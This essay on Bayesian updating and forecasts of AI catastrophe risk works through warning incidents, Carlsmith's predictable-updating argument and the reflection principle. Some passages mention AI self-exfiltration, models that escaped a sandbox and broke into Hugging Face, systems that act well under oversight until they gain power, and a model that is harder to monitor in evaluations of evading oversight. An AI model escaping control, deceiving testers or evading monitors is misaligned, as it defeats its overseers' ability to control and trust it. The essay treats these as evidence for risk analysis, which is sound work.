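Stock investors have money at stake, but market prices suggest that they give too little weight to the absence of news. In *No News is News*, Giglio and Shue (2013) studied more than 5,000 company mergers announced between 1970 and 2010. The hazard, which is the chance that a still-pending merger completes in a given week, starts near zero, peaks around the 25th week and falls back to nearly zero after a year. Average returns rose and fell with the hazard. For cash deals, they were about 0.2% a week at the start and more than 0.4% around the 25th week. If investors had taken the hazard fully into account, they would have bid prices up ahead of the weeks when completion was likely, and average returns would have been about the same at every stage. The prices implied that investors saw about 25% less variation in the hazard than there was. Giglio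 and Shue concluded that changes in risk or in the difficulty of trading couldn't explain the pattern. Their results fit an account in which retail investors cause the mispricing and trading costs keep more sophisticated investors from removing all of it.

Lewis guesses, without offering data, that weaker forecasters mostly err by being overconfident and by reacting too much to recent news. The mergers suggest underreaction instead, at least when the evidence is that nothing has happened, and so did Nordhaus's economic and energy forecasts. A forecast that drifts down through a quiet year may therefore be right to fall, but fall too fast or too slowly.

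### A warning incident that may never come

AI catastrophe has no timetable as a bus route does, but the same arithmetic applies if some earlier event would serve as a warning. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 10% that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She defines a serious warning incident as an AI system copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control and running there for a week before anyone stops it. She thinks such an incident has a 2% chance each month if catastrophe is coming, and a one-third of 1% chance if it isn't. The numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out the possibility that the catastrophe itself arrives while she is watching for the warning.

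Imagine 3,000 worlds that look the same to her. Catastrophe is coming in 300 of them, and 6 of these (2%) have an incident in the first month. Of the other 2,700, 9 (one-third of 1%) have one. If she sees an incident, she is in one of those 15 worlds, and her credence in catastrophe rises to 6/15, or 40%. If she sees no incident, she is in one of the remaining 2,985 worlds. Catastrophe is coming in 294 of those, so her credence falls to 9.85%.

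There is a 0.5% chance that the incident happens and raises her credence by 30 points, and a 99.5% chance that the month is quiet and her credence falls by about 0.15 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives about 0.15 points in each direction, so her expected credence is still 10%.

She repeats the calculation each month, starting from wherever the last one left her:

| Month | Credence if every month so far has been quiet | Credence if the first incident comes this month |
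|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.85% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 9.55% | 39.2% |
| 6 | 9.13% | 38.0% |
| 9 | 8.71% | 36.8% |
| 12 | 8.32% | 35.6% |

The chance of a whole year without an incident is 0.98¹², or 78%, if catastrophe is coming and about 96% if it isn't. Weighted by her credences, these average about 94%, so in that share of years she will lower her estimate twelve times in a row and finish near 8.3%. In the other 6% of years, at least one incident happens and her final estimate averages about 38%. Weighted by their exact probabilities, the quiet years contribute 7.85 percentage points and the rest contribute 2.15, which sum to 10.

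An observer who saw only her monthly numbers might well accuse her of failing to anticipate the trend. If she kept watching under the same assumptions, she would have a 77% chance of five years without an incident. In that case, she would lower her credence sixty times in a row, to 3.9%. Although she could have predicted the likely direction of every cut, she would have had no reason to make any of them early.

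It matters that the jump comes from a warning, because people survive to make the large upward update. Suppose she had instead asked whether AI would cause human extinction by a deadline, with nothing else to learn from along the way. Each month without extinction would lower her credence, as in Lewis's deadline questions, but the extinction that balanced those falls would leave nobody to record the rise. Every published series of such estimates would only go down, however good the forecasters were. A warning can also occur without a catastrophe following. Even after seeing one in the first month, the forecaster thinks there will probably be no catastrophe.

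### "Yes" requires only the possibility of silence

She makes her monthly cuts because she treats the absence of an incident as evidence. Some people resist this because they have seen nothing that shows AI is safe. Demski addresses a similar resistance when discussing a principle from Scott Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No*. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a group is considering an activity that will work only if everybody is keen. Everyone says they are, but the activity goes poorly. Their "yes" meant little because nobody could comfortably have said "no". *yes and requires the possibility of no because* explains the principle through entropy, the average amount of information in an answer, which is zero if you already know what the answer will be.

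Demski accepts the principle but warns that it doesn't require a test to be able to return an explicit "no". When Demski wonders, while awake, whether this might be a dream, a careful look around settles the matter. In a dream, Demski almost never manages to carry out that check. The check therefore almost never returns "you are dreaming", but completing it is still good evidence of being awake, because that happens almost only when awake. Similarly, the axioms of set theory might one day yield a proof that they contradict themselves, but they can't yield a proof of their own consistency unless they are in fact inconsistent. A proof of inconsistency would still be decisive, even though the only alternative is that no such proof ever turns up.

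In symbols, let obs(E) mean that the person has observed E. The rule then reads:

P(H) = P(H | obs(E)) × P(obs(E)) + P(H | not-obs(E)) × P(not-obs(E))

The second term includes silence, such as the house buyer's missing letter, as well as cases in which the person observed that E is false. In the AI example, no event ever shows that catastrophe isn't coming. If the forecaster waited for one before lowering her estimate, she would stay at 10% through every quiet month and go to 40% after an incident. Her estimate would then rise by an average of 0.15 percentage points a month.

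The formula also applies when she might not hear about an incident. Suppose that companies hide half of all incidents, whether or not catastrophe is coming. A report would still raise her credence to 40%, because the likelihood ratio is still six to one, but the chance of a report in the first month falls to 0.25%. A month without a report now lowers her credence only to 9.92%, about half as far as before, because an incident may have happened and been hidden.

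Demski similarly advises estimating how convincing a case you would expect from someone who argues for a fixed conclusion, then updating on how the actual case differs from that estimate. If the forecaster reads a monthly essay by someone who always argues that AI is dangerous, another alarming essay gives her almost no new evidence. A stronger case than she expected should raise her credence, and a weaker one should lower it, even if every sentence argues for danger. Someone whose credence rises a little with each essay, whatever its quality, is reasoning like the witch-hunters in Spee's account, and the fact that updates can be skewed does not justify this.

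### Why the jump has to be named in advance

Forecasters can use skew to excuse too much. Someone whose estimate has fallen for a year can say that a rare jump upward would have balanced the decline, and someone whose estimate has risen can appeal to a reassuring discovery that hasn't come yet. If they never say what the jump would be, a quiet record can't refute them. A forecaster who is right about the warning incident will go through a quiet year 94% of the time, while one who worries about an incident that could never happen will do so every time. A quiet year therefore favours the view that the incident could never happen by only 1.06 to 1, and even five quiet years favour it by only 1.3 to 1.

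Economists have the same difficulty with theories that explain share prices by investors' fear of rare disasters. Economic records contain too few disasters to establish how likely or how bad they are, so researchers infer those numbers partly from the prices they are trying to explain. *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* (Chen, Dou and Kogan, 2019) measures how heavily a model relies on this kind of inference and proves that, as the reliance grows without limit, even the best statistical tests lose their power to reject a wrong model. Models that rely on it heavily also tend to fit past data well and new data badly. A forecaster who infers the probability of the jump from the slope of their own estimates is doing something similar, since the inferred probability will always fit those estimates.

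Sometimes the rare event does happen. Mexico kept the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than twenty years, and in the 1970s Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than comparable American ones. Investors seemed to be demanding compensation for the risk of a devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. Nobody could have told from the years before 1976 alone whether the investors were being foolish or careful.

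Lewis would check a forecaster's calibration over many questions, but that helps little with someone known for a single estimate about one catastrophe. Such a person can still write down, before the quiet period begins, which observation would cause the jump, how likely it is in the next month, and what their credence would be afterward. Because the expected rise must equal the expected fall, these figures determine how much their credence should change after a month without that observation.

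Suppose a colleague of the forecaster lowers his estimate from 10% to 9% after one quiet month, citing the same warning incident, with the same 0.5% monthly chance and the same jump to 40%. Those numbers justify a cut of only 0.15 points. To justify a full point, he would have to think the incident had a 3.2% chance of happening that month, or about one chance in three over a year at a constant rate. Even if the incident would raise his estimate to 100%, its monthly chance would have to be 1.1%, which is still above 0.5%. If he really expects a warning that soon, he should say so now so that other people can watch for it. If he doesn't, most of his cut must have come from other evidence or a mistake.

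## The view that some forecasters should expect to grow more worried before they grow less

The forecaster who watched for a warning incident could expect to grow calmer, because most months would pass without one. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) starts with people who grew more worried. When a new AI model such as GPT-4 comes out and is better than the last one, many people who weren't worried about AI catastrophe become much more worried, even if they had expected AI to keep improving. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, had noticed this pattern in himself and partly blames gut feelings that lag behind what people already believe. He thinks repeated increases in worry are usually a warning sign about a person's reasoning, but he also describes a reasonable view of AI on which a coherent person should expect to become more worried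 first and less worried later.

### Why a sceptic should usually expect to grow calmer

Like Lewis and Demski, whose discussions he credits, Carlsmith holds that people can often predict the direction of their next update. By default, he thinks they should expect to move toward whatever they now think is true, because evidence is more likely to move them toward the truth than away from it.

In one of his examples, a person is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election and is about to watch a debate. If debate winners usually go on to win the election, this person should expect the candidate to win the debate too. If, for illustration, the election's eventual winner wins the debate 80% of the time, the person's confidence has a 74% chance of rising to 97% and a 26% chance of dropping to 69%.

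The same default applies to AI. A sceptic presumably expects reassuring developments, which might include progress stalling, researchers learning to read the inner workings of AI models, or testers looking for deception and finding none. As these predictions come true, the sceptic should feel safer. A sceptic who keeps getting more worried is repeatedly seeing things they had thought unlikely, or else never held the low credence they stated.

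*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) proves a theorem close to this default. For any level, such as 60%, someone who knows the truth will think a Bayesian's credence in the truth is at least as likely to end up above that level as the Bayesian thinks it is. The two builders in the house example knew the truth, and each expected the buyer's credence to move toward it on average.

But this theorem doesn't mean that evidence will *probably* move a person toward the truth. A few large moves toward the truth can outweigh many small moves away from it, and the exception to the default depends on this.

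### A river that probably has a waterfall

Carlsmith credits the exception to Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. Suppose you are in a boat on a river, and you are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign a mile from here that says so. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 80% × 10%, or 8%.

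Out of 100 such rivers, 20 have no waterfall, 72 have a small one and 8 have a big one:

| River | Number out of 100 | Credence in dying at the start | After one mile | After two miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waterfall | 20 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Small waterfall | 72 | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Big waterfall | 8 | 8% | 10% | 100% |

You have an 80% chance of passing the first mile without seeing a sign, which would raise your credence in dying from 8% to 10%. You have a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. The average change is zero, yet you can be 80% sure that you are about to become more worried about something you are 92% sure won't happen. The most likely path, which occurs in 72 rivers out of 100, is that your credence rises to 10% and then falls to zero.

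The theorem still holds here. You survive on 92 of the 100 rivers. At the first mile, your credence in dying rises to 10% on 72 of those rivers and drops to zero on the other 20, for an average of 7.8%. Seeing whether the sign is there therefore moves survivors' credence toward the truth by 0.2 percentage points on average, even though most survivors update in the wrong direction.

Grace's other example is a car trip planned for 3 pm, with a 10% chance that it falls through. Carlsmith gives no figure for the risk of an accident, so suppose that it is 10 in 100,000 if the trip goes ahead and that the drive takes four hours. At 10 am, the chance of an accident that day is 9 in 100,000. If the trip is equally likely to fall through at any time before 3 pm, the chance rises to about 9.5 in 100,000 by 12:30 pm if nobody has cancelled. It reaches 10 at departure, falls to about 5 halfway through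 the drive, and is zero on arrival. The chance rises before departure because time is passing without a cancellation, then falls during the drive because time is passing without an accident.

### A likely precondition and a small risk

In both examples, the harm requires a precondition that will probably be met, and the risk is small even if it is met. Let a be the credence in the precondition and r the credence in the harm if the precondition is met. If the harm can't happen otherwise, the credence in it is:

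P(harm) = a × r

If the precondition is confirmed, which has probability a, and the person has learned nothing else, the credence rises by r × (1 − a) to r. If the precondition fails, which has probability 1 − a, the credence falls by a × r to zero. Each change multiplied by its probability has size a × r × (1 − a), so the rise and fall cancel on average. The person should expect to become more worried if a is above one half, and should still expect the harm not to happen if a × r is below one half.

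Confirmation multiplies the credence by 1/a, which is 1.25 in the river example, so it can justify only a small increase in worry. As Carlsmith points out, a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% can't explain the jump by the missing sign. The passenger has either learned something about the size of the waterfall or started with the wrong credence.

For AI, the precondition is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. Suppose someone thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive by 2070, that it would bring a small risk of killing everyone, and that good evidence about this risk will be hard to get in advance. They also think humanity is almost certainly safe from AI without AGI. This person should become more worried as AI keeps improving, since each year of progress makes AGI more likely. If AGI arrives and people live with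 it safely for long enough, they should become less worried.

A public estimate from September 2026 partly fits this pattern. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) reports that the researcher Evan Hubinger considers the current risk low but gives a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone in the future without proper safeguards. If nearly all the danger lies with later systems, a year without disaster from today's systems is only slightly reassuring, while news that the later ones are closer is alarming.

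Even a person who doubts that AGI will come may expect to become more worried for a while. Suppose they give it a 40% chance and think that progress will otherwise stall, with the stall equally likely to come in any of the next six years. The chance of a stall in the first year is then 10%, so they are 90% sure that their credence in AGI will rise that year, to 44%. With r at 10%, their credence in catastrophe would rise from 4% to 4.4%. Over the six years, though, they think a stall is more likely than not, and a stall would bring their credence in catastrophe down to zero.

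### GPT-6 as an example and as a product

Carlsmith also gives an example in which you are 80% sure that GPT-6, which didn't exist in 2023, will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, your credence in AI catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Your credence today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32.

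He uses the example mainly to expose a mistake. Many people who would put the risk at 50% after meeting a scary-smart GPT-6 might say 10% when asked years earlier. But if they see an 80% chance of ending at 50%, their estimate now should be at least 40%, because that outcome alone contributes 40 points to their expected future estimate. A person can foresee a probable rise to 50% from 42%, but not from 10%.

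OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. It is also the first model OpenAI has placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Readers who adopted the example's numbers in 2023 and consider Astra scary smart should have moved to 50%. Any further rise needs another explanation, because they already thought such a model was likely.

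The 42% was only an illustration. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, states his own estimate more loosely, as a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He says he became more pessimistic while working out in detail the most promising plan he knew of for making superintelligent AI safe. He thinks the plan needs either good luck or a great deal of rapid research by less capable AI systems, whose work people will find increasingly hard to check. In the two-stage model, he raised r, the risk given advanced AI, by thinking harder about the problem before such AI had arrived.

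In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from after his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith expects more evidence about r. He wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He also accepts that people may learn things that make the available ways of slowing it down a bad idea on balance. He said both before GPT-6 was released, so neither statement shows how the model affected his estimate.

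### How much early evidence would cancel the rise

The passenger on the river grows more worried only because nobody upstream can hear how big the waterfall is. Carlsmith states the condition this way: "The truth about the future must fail to leak backwards into the past." He doubts that this is entirely true of AI. Things may look fine until just before they go badly wrong, but he expects at least some clues and thinks people should look hard for them.

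He also objects to people who assume that the clues can only be bad. In 2018 he overheard someone who worried about AI say they would accept empirical arguments for being more worried, but only a priori arguments for being less worried. Conservation of expected evidence rules this out, as it did for the accusers Spee described.

The main reply to the exception is that weaker AI systems give partial evidence about stronger ones, and some of that evidence has already arrived. Fried recalls that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during testing and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report as finding that today's systems aren't capable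 of causing humanity to lose control, so nobody has been able to observe what a system with that ability would do.

It takes surprisingly little early evidence to reverse the likely direction. Keep the numbers from the river, with an 80% chance of advanced AI and a 10% chance that it is deadly if it comes. Now suppose that researchers test weaker systems before it arrives, and that the test comes back clean 90% of the time if advanced AI will be safe. The rest depends on how often it comes back clean if advanced AI will be deadly:

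| Chance of a clean test if advanced AI will be deadly | Credence when advanced AI arrives, after a clean test | Credence after an alarming test | Chance of ending above the initial 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the test reveals nothing) | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 85% | 9.5% | 14% | 80% |
| 70% | just under 8% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% | 14% |

We can check the third row by counting. Out of 1,000 worlds, 800 get advanced AI, which is deadly in 80 and safe in 720. A clean test comes before 56 of the deadly arrivals and 648 of the safe ones, so the credence after a clean test is 56 out of 704, or 7.95%. An alarming test comes before the other 24 deadly arrivals and 72 safe ones, so the credence after an alarming test is 24 out of 96, or 25%. In the remaining 200 worlds, advanced AI never comes and the credence falls to zero. The average credence across all 1,000 worlds is still 8%.

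Even a poor test, one that deadly AI would pass 70% of the time, cuts the chance of becoming more worried from 80% to 10%. A clean result cancels the whole rise in worry if deadly AI is less than about 78% as likely as safe AI to produce it. Carlsmith's default therefore applies again to forecasters who expect evidence at least this good: they should expect to grow slightly calmer as advanced AI approaches, with a small chance of becoming much more worried.

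Still, many clues are weaker than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers two theories about sending new kinds of weapons to Ukraine. In one, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon, and in the other, the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new weapons sent without a nuclear strike should still give 48.5% to the dangerous theory. If each test of weaker AI systems were equally uninformative, three clean tests would leave the credence in catastrophe at 9.5% when advanced AI arrived. Thirteen would be needed to bring it below 8%.

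Dangerous systems might also pass tests because they behave well as long as people have power over them. Carlsmith mentions "King Lear problems", named after the king whose elder daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Suppose this happens in half of the cases in which the 70% test would otherwise catch a deadly system. Deadly AI then passes 85% of the time, as in the second row of the table, and the forecaster should again expect to become more worried.

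Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than before in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. OpenAI also said that the model still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. If monitoring gets worse, an evaluation that finds no problems will be weaker evidence of safety, and more forecasters will have little reason to be reassured by an absence of warning signs.

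The two assumptions imply different paths for a forecaster's worry. If evidence about the danger stays hidden, worry should rise slowly with news of AI progress, stay the same after safety tests, and fall only after people have lived with advanced AI for some time. If useful evidence arrives early, worry should usually drift down before advanced AI arrives, but jump if a test goes badly. A forecaster who says the evidence is hidden but raised her estimate after the Hugging Face break-in has abandoned the first assumption. She must then also lower her estimate after clean tests, by an amount that depends on how likely she thought they were.

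The exception also weakens as the precondition becomes more certain. Someone who is 80% sure of advanced AI can expect confirmation to multiply their credence in catastrophe by 1.25, but for someone who is 95% sure, the factor is only 1.05. At 95%, even the test that deadly AI passes 85% of the time is enough to cancel the rise. Anyone who agrees with Brockman that AGI is already here can expect no further rise of this kind. Someone whose precondition is AI that could take control from humanity may still expect one if they aren't yet sure that such a system will be built.

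## The view that the rule applies only loosely to the numbers people state

The forecasters in the calculations so far all knew what they would believe after each possible observation. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity may never have thought about how observations would change that estimate. Their number may be closer to a report of how worried they feel than to a credence with a set of possible future values.

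Carlsmith illustrates this point with an imaginary dialogue. A questioner asks for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says it is very low and, when pressed for a number, answers one in 10⁵⁰. The questioner ridicules this, so the other person tries one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that the estimate has risen ten-billion-fold, a change that someone with coherent beliefs would have thought almost impossible when their estimate was one in 10⁵⁰.

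The person received no evidence about potatoes between the two answers. They had no distribution over future potato estimates, and made up one number under pressure and then another. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to call the change an update. Tiny numbers make the problem worse, because both answers mean "no" even though one is ten billion times the other. He thinks debates about the rough probability of AI catastrophe are worth having and very different from the potato case, but he warns people not to confuse an abstract model of themselves with themselves.

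### Moods and half-remembered evidence

Carlsmith's worry about AI changes from day to day. Some days he can't see how things could go well. On others he has to remind himself of the argument for catastrophe, which then sounds suspiciously specific because it involves many AI systems deceiving people together and then rising up all at once. His moods can change without any news, whereas a coherent credence changes in response to news. Such a credence can be volatile if the news is, though there are limits on how many large swings a person can expect.

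Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, with different parts coming to mind at different times. To see what this would do, suppose a woman knows six equally strong considerations about AI. Three of them each double the odds of catastrophe and three each halve the odds. She starts from odds of 1:9, so all six together leave her at 10%. But each day only three of the six, picked at random, come to mind:

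| What she remembers | Share of days | Her estimate that day |
|---|---|---|
| Three alarming considerations | 5% | 47% |
| Two alarming, one reassuring | 45% | 18% |
| One alarming, two reassuring | 45% | 5% |
| Three reassuring considerations | 5% | 1% |

Her daily estimates average 13%, so on an 18% day she can expect her estimate to fall by an average of five points the next day, and on a 5% day she can expect it to rise by an average of nearly eight. A bookmaker could exploit this mean drift with tickets that pay $100 if catastrophe occurs, buying them from her for $5 on calm days and selling them back for $18 on worried ones. But she shouldn't correct the drift by moving to 13%, because her evidence supports 10%, and averaging over a longer period wouldn't fix the error. She would do better to write down all six considerations and look at the list before giving a number.

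*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) cites work by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler in which people's guesses behaved like random draws from an underlying probability distribution. If AI risk estimates behave the same way, part of the difference between two numbers from the same person is noise, which also makes it harder to test statistically for bias.

### Matching your future self

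Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle concerns how a person should treat the credence they will have later. Write Cr₀ for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for their credences at some later time. The principle is:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

If you suppose that you will later have credence r in a claim A, your credence in A under that supposition should be r. This means you should treat your future self as an expert, so your present credence should equal your expected future credence.

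Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, distinguishes van Fraassen's principle from two weaker ones. One requires only that your present credence equal the average of the credences you anticipate, and the other only that it lie somewhere in their range. Changes in credence caused by mood can satisfy both and still violate van Fraassen's principle. Suppose a man at 10% knows that he will say 15% tomorrow if he sleeps badly and 5% if he sleeps well, and that each is equally likely. The average is 10%, so he satisfies both weaker principles. But a bad night's sleep is not evidence about AI, so if he supposes that he will say 15% tomorrow, he should still be at 10% today, while van Fraassen's principle would require 15% on that supposition.

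He should also expect to be less accurate if such moods affect his estimate. If he gives 10% whatever his mood, he expects a squared error of 0.09. If he lets his estimate vary with his sleep, he expects 0.0925. Huttegger proves more generally that a person who minimizes their expected inaccuracy, on a natural class of measures, will satisfy reflection.

### When a foreseen change is no reason to move

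Critics of reflection soon produced cases in which following it would be a mistake. According to van Fraassen (1995), most resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his judgment would fail when he heard the Sirens sing. This type includes Briggs's examples of a drug that makes people think they can fly and a diner who will forget that she ate spaghetti.

You can foresee losing confidence even without losing a memory. In a case by Frank Arntzenius that Briggs discusses, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. Suppose you are on the mountain path and can see where you are. When you arrive, you will remember the mountains correctly, but your credence that you came that way will be 50%, because you would have the same memories if you had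 come by sea. Foreseeing this gives you no reason to doubt now that you are on the mountain path.

Carlsmith gives the example of a nervous flyer who, on the ground, puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million, but knows that on board she will feel sure it is at least one in a hundred. She is terrified on every flight, and only one flight in ten million crashes, so knowing that she will be terrified leaves the chance at one in ten million. If she raised her estimate at the gate to avoid a predictable change later, she would only make the same mistake earlier.

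Many cases mix good judgment with bad. In one example, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will completely believe whatever he tells you. If he says heads, he is either reporting what he knows (90%), guessing correctly (5%) or guessing wrongly (5%). So your current credence in heads, conditional on your later becoming certain of it, should be 95%. The five-point reduction from 100% is Briggs's correction for expected error.

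The same correction works for AI risk. Suppose a forecaster is sure she will say 30% after trying the next AI model. If she thinks her evidence will then support only 10%, her estimate should be 10% now, however frightened she expects to be. If she thinks it will support 30%, her estimate should be 30% now. If she considers the two equally likely, her estimate should be 20%, because she expects to overshoot by 10 points on average.

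Carlsmith says that choosing between a distant view and a close one takes judgment. On AI, he usually trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen more and because he thinks some things are hard to grasp from a distance. He writes that a journalist may have the right casualty count, but he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. The argument can also support less alarm, because he adds that someone who defers to a more frightened future self can't dismiss a calmer one as biased.

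Expecting to lose confidence later can also be a good reason to lower it now. One of Briggs's cases, adapted from Luc Bovens, concerns a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence today if she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly. Some philosophers instead treat the case as another exception, since she hasn't yet seen any evidence against her own result.

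It can be hard to decide which kind of case you are in. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is 90% sure of becoming a believer if she enrolls at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She may regard the degree as an education, as a corruption of her standards, or as some of both. She has to match the credence she expects to have only if she regards it purely as an education. Someone who expects to become more worried after taking a job among AI safety researchers faces the same question, and can't settle it from the predicted change alone.

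People who foresee their mistakes can sometimes plan around them. Isaacs and Russell add a likely mistake to the case of the old friend who may turn out to be a stranger. A woman waiting in a café plans, as before, to become certain if her friend comes in and to stay at 50% if a stranger does. But half the time when a stranger comes in, she will react as though it were her friend.

Out of 100 arrivals, 50 are her friend and 50 are strangers. She would go to 100% for her friend and for 25 of the strangers, and stay at 50% for the other 25. Her average credence would be 87.5%, far above the 50% she started with. She can do better by planning to go to only 67% when she thinks she sees her friend, and to 0% when she thinks she sees a stranger. Her friend accounts for 50 of the 75 arrivals she takes to be her friend, so 67% is right, and her average credence is 50% again. She now satisfies conservation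 of expected evidence because she allows for her errors, even though she is no better at recognizing faces.

### When the old number was wrong

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

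Someone who puts the risk at 5% should think it less than 50% likely that their estimate will ever pass 10%. Carlsmith isn't sure that he received enough bad news to justify the change in his own estimate. He allows that he may have been wrong in 2021, in which case he writes that it is "best to just say oops".

He worries that people will use the rule to defend their old estimates. A sceptic might once have put the risk at one in five million. She then sees an AI system deceive its testers and sees AI run laboratories with little supervision, and 20% now seems right to her, a million times her old estimate. Under the rule, her old estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 20%, so she may be tempted to settle on something much lower to stay consistent. But if the old number was as arbitrary as the potato estimates, it isn't evidence about AI and gives her no reason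 to lower her new estimate.

Carlsmith grants that people may have forgotten something they knew when they made their earlier estimates. He still advises learning more from the world than from one's old estimates, and gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe and then see signs of hope. He suspects that embarrassment, status and group loyalty do more to stop people from changing their minds than respect for old probabilities does, and he asks others not to mock those who do change their minds.

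His advice works best for a single correction. Someone who announces an error in the same direction every few months should ask what they expect the next correction to be. If they expect it to raise or lower their estimate on average, their current estimate still leaves something out.

### What the rule can still check

Carlsmith used the rule to find the problem with his 5%. He needed only his overall estimate, his probability of advanced AI, and his estimate of the risk if it came, not a distribution over his future moods. People can compare such numbers in one sitting, so they can't blame a mismatch on a change of mood.

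He applies the same check to someone who will keep their estimate of AI risk below one in a thousand until the argument for it appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If this person thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next ten years, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%, that possibility alone contributes more than 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand. Their present estimate is therefore too low.

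Some philosophers would loosen the rule much further. David Christensen argues that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that people couldn't reason or plan without some coherence between their earlier and later selves, though it mustn't be so strict that they can never change their minds. But Briggs thinks a person can expect to violate reflection without being incoherent, because they may suspect, perhaps correctly, that they will reason badly later. Briggs calls this self-doubt.

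The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of radical probabilism abandons more of the standard account but keeps the rule. Under this theory, people may change their credences just by thinking for longer, without becoming certain of any observation or following a formula they chose in advance. Even so, Brian Skyrms's *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006) derives the martingale property from coherence over time, without assuming any model of how beliefs change.

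The betting argument against mean drift shows why this is possible. The bookmaker profits from the gap between a forecaster's price today and the price she expects to consider fair next month, and he doesn't need to know why her price will change.

This argument assumes that she is willing to trade at her future prices, and she might well refuse if she expected someone to drug her. Huttegger therefore defends reflection as a requirement for anyone who believes she updates rationally, including someone who is "just going to think about some topic". Van Fraassen extended the principle to opinions that aren't precise numbers, so it can also apply to people who have only a vague sense of the risk. In that form, it requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they may come to have. A woman who says "somewhere between 5% and 10%" but expects every opinion she might hold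 next year to be above 20% fails even this test, unless she distrusts her future judgment.

A failed test doesn't show what the mistake is. Suppose a forecaster is at 5% and thinks there is a 60% chance that she will be at 12% next year. That possibility alone contributes 7.2 points to her expected future estimate, so her numbers conflict. She could raise her present estimate to at least 7.2%. She could decide that next year's evidence would justify no more than about 8%, or that she is less than 42% likely to reach 12%. Or she could keep all three numbers and admit that she expects to overreact. An observer who only sees her estimate go from 5% to 12% can't even tell whether she made a mistake, because a coherent forecaster could make the same change. If she did, the old number may have been too low, the new one too high, or she may have misjudged the evidence in between.

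## How far and how often a coherent credence can be expected to move

All four views allow a coherent credence to fall slightly in most months and rise sharply in a rare one. They disagree about how much of this movement a person may expect. The forecaster at 5% couldn't coherently be 60% sure of reaching 12%, and similar limits apply to how confident the forecaster can be of any other rise, fall or series of swings.

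### The ceiling on a rise

Suppose a woman has a credence of 1% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. We can represent this as 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to her now, 10 of which end in catastrophe. If she is coherent, she must expect catastrophe in at least a tenth of the worlds where her credence ever reaches 10%. Since only 10 worlds end in catastrophe, her credence can reach 10% in at most 100 of the 1,000. The chance that it ever does is therefore at most 10%.

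The general proof imagines that she freezes her credence at a certain point. Let p be her credence now, q a higher one, and A the chance that she ever reaches q. Suppose she decides to stop updating the first time she is at q or above. Until then, each update averages zero, and afterward her credence doesn't change. However many months go by, then, the average over all the paths she might take is still p. On a share A of those paths she ends up frozen at q or higher, and on the rest her credence can't be below zero. Therefore:

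p ≥ A × q + (1 − A) × 0

A ≤ p / q

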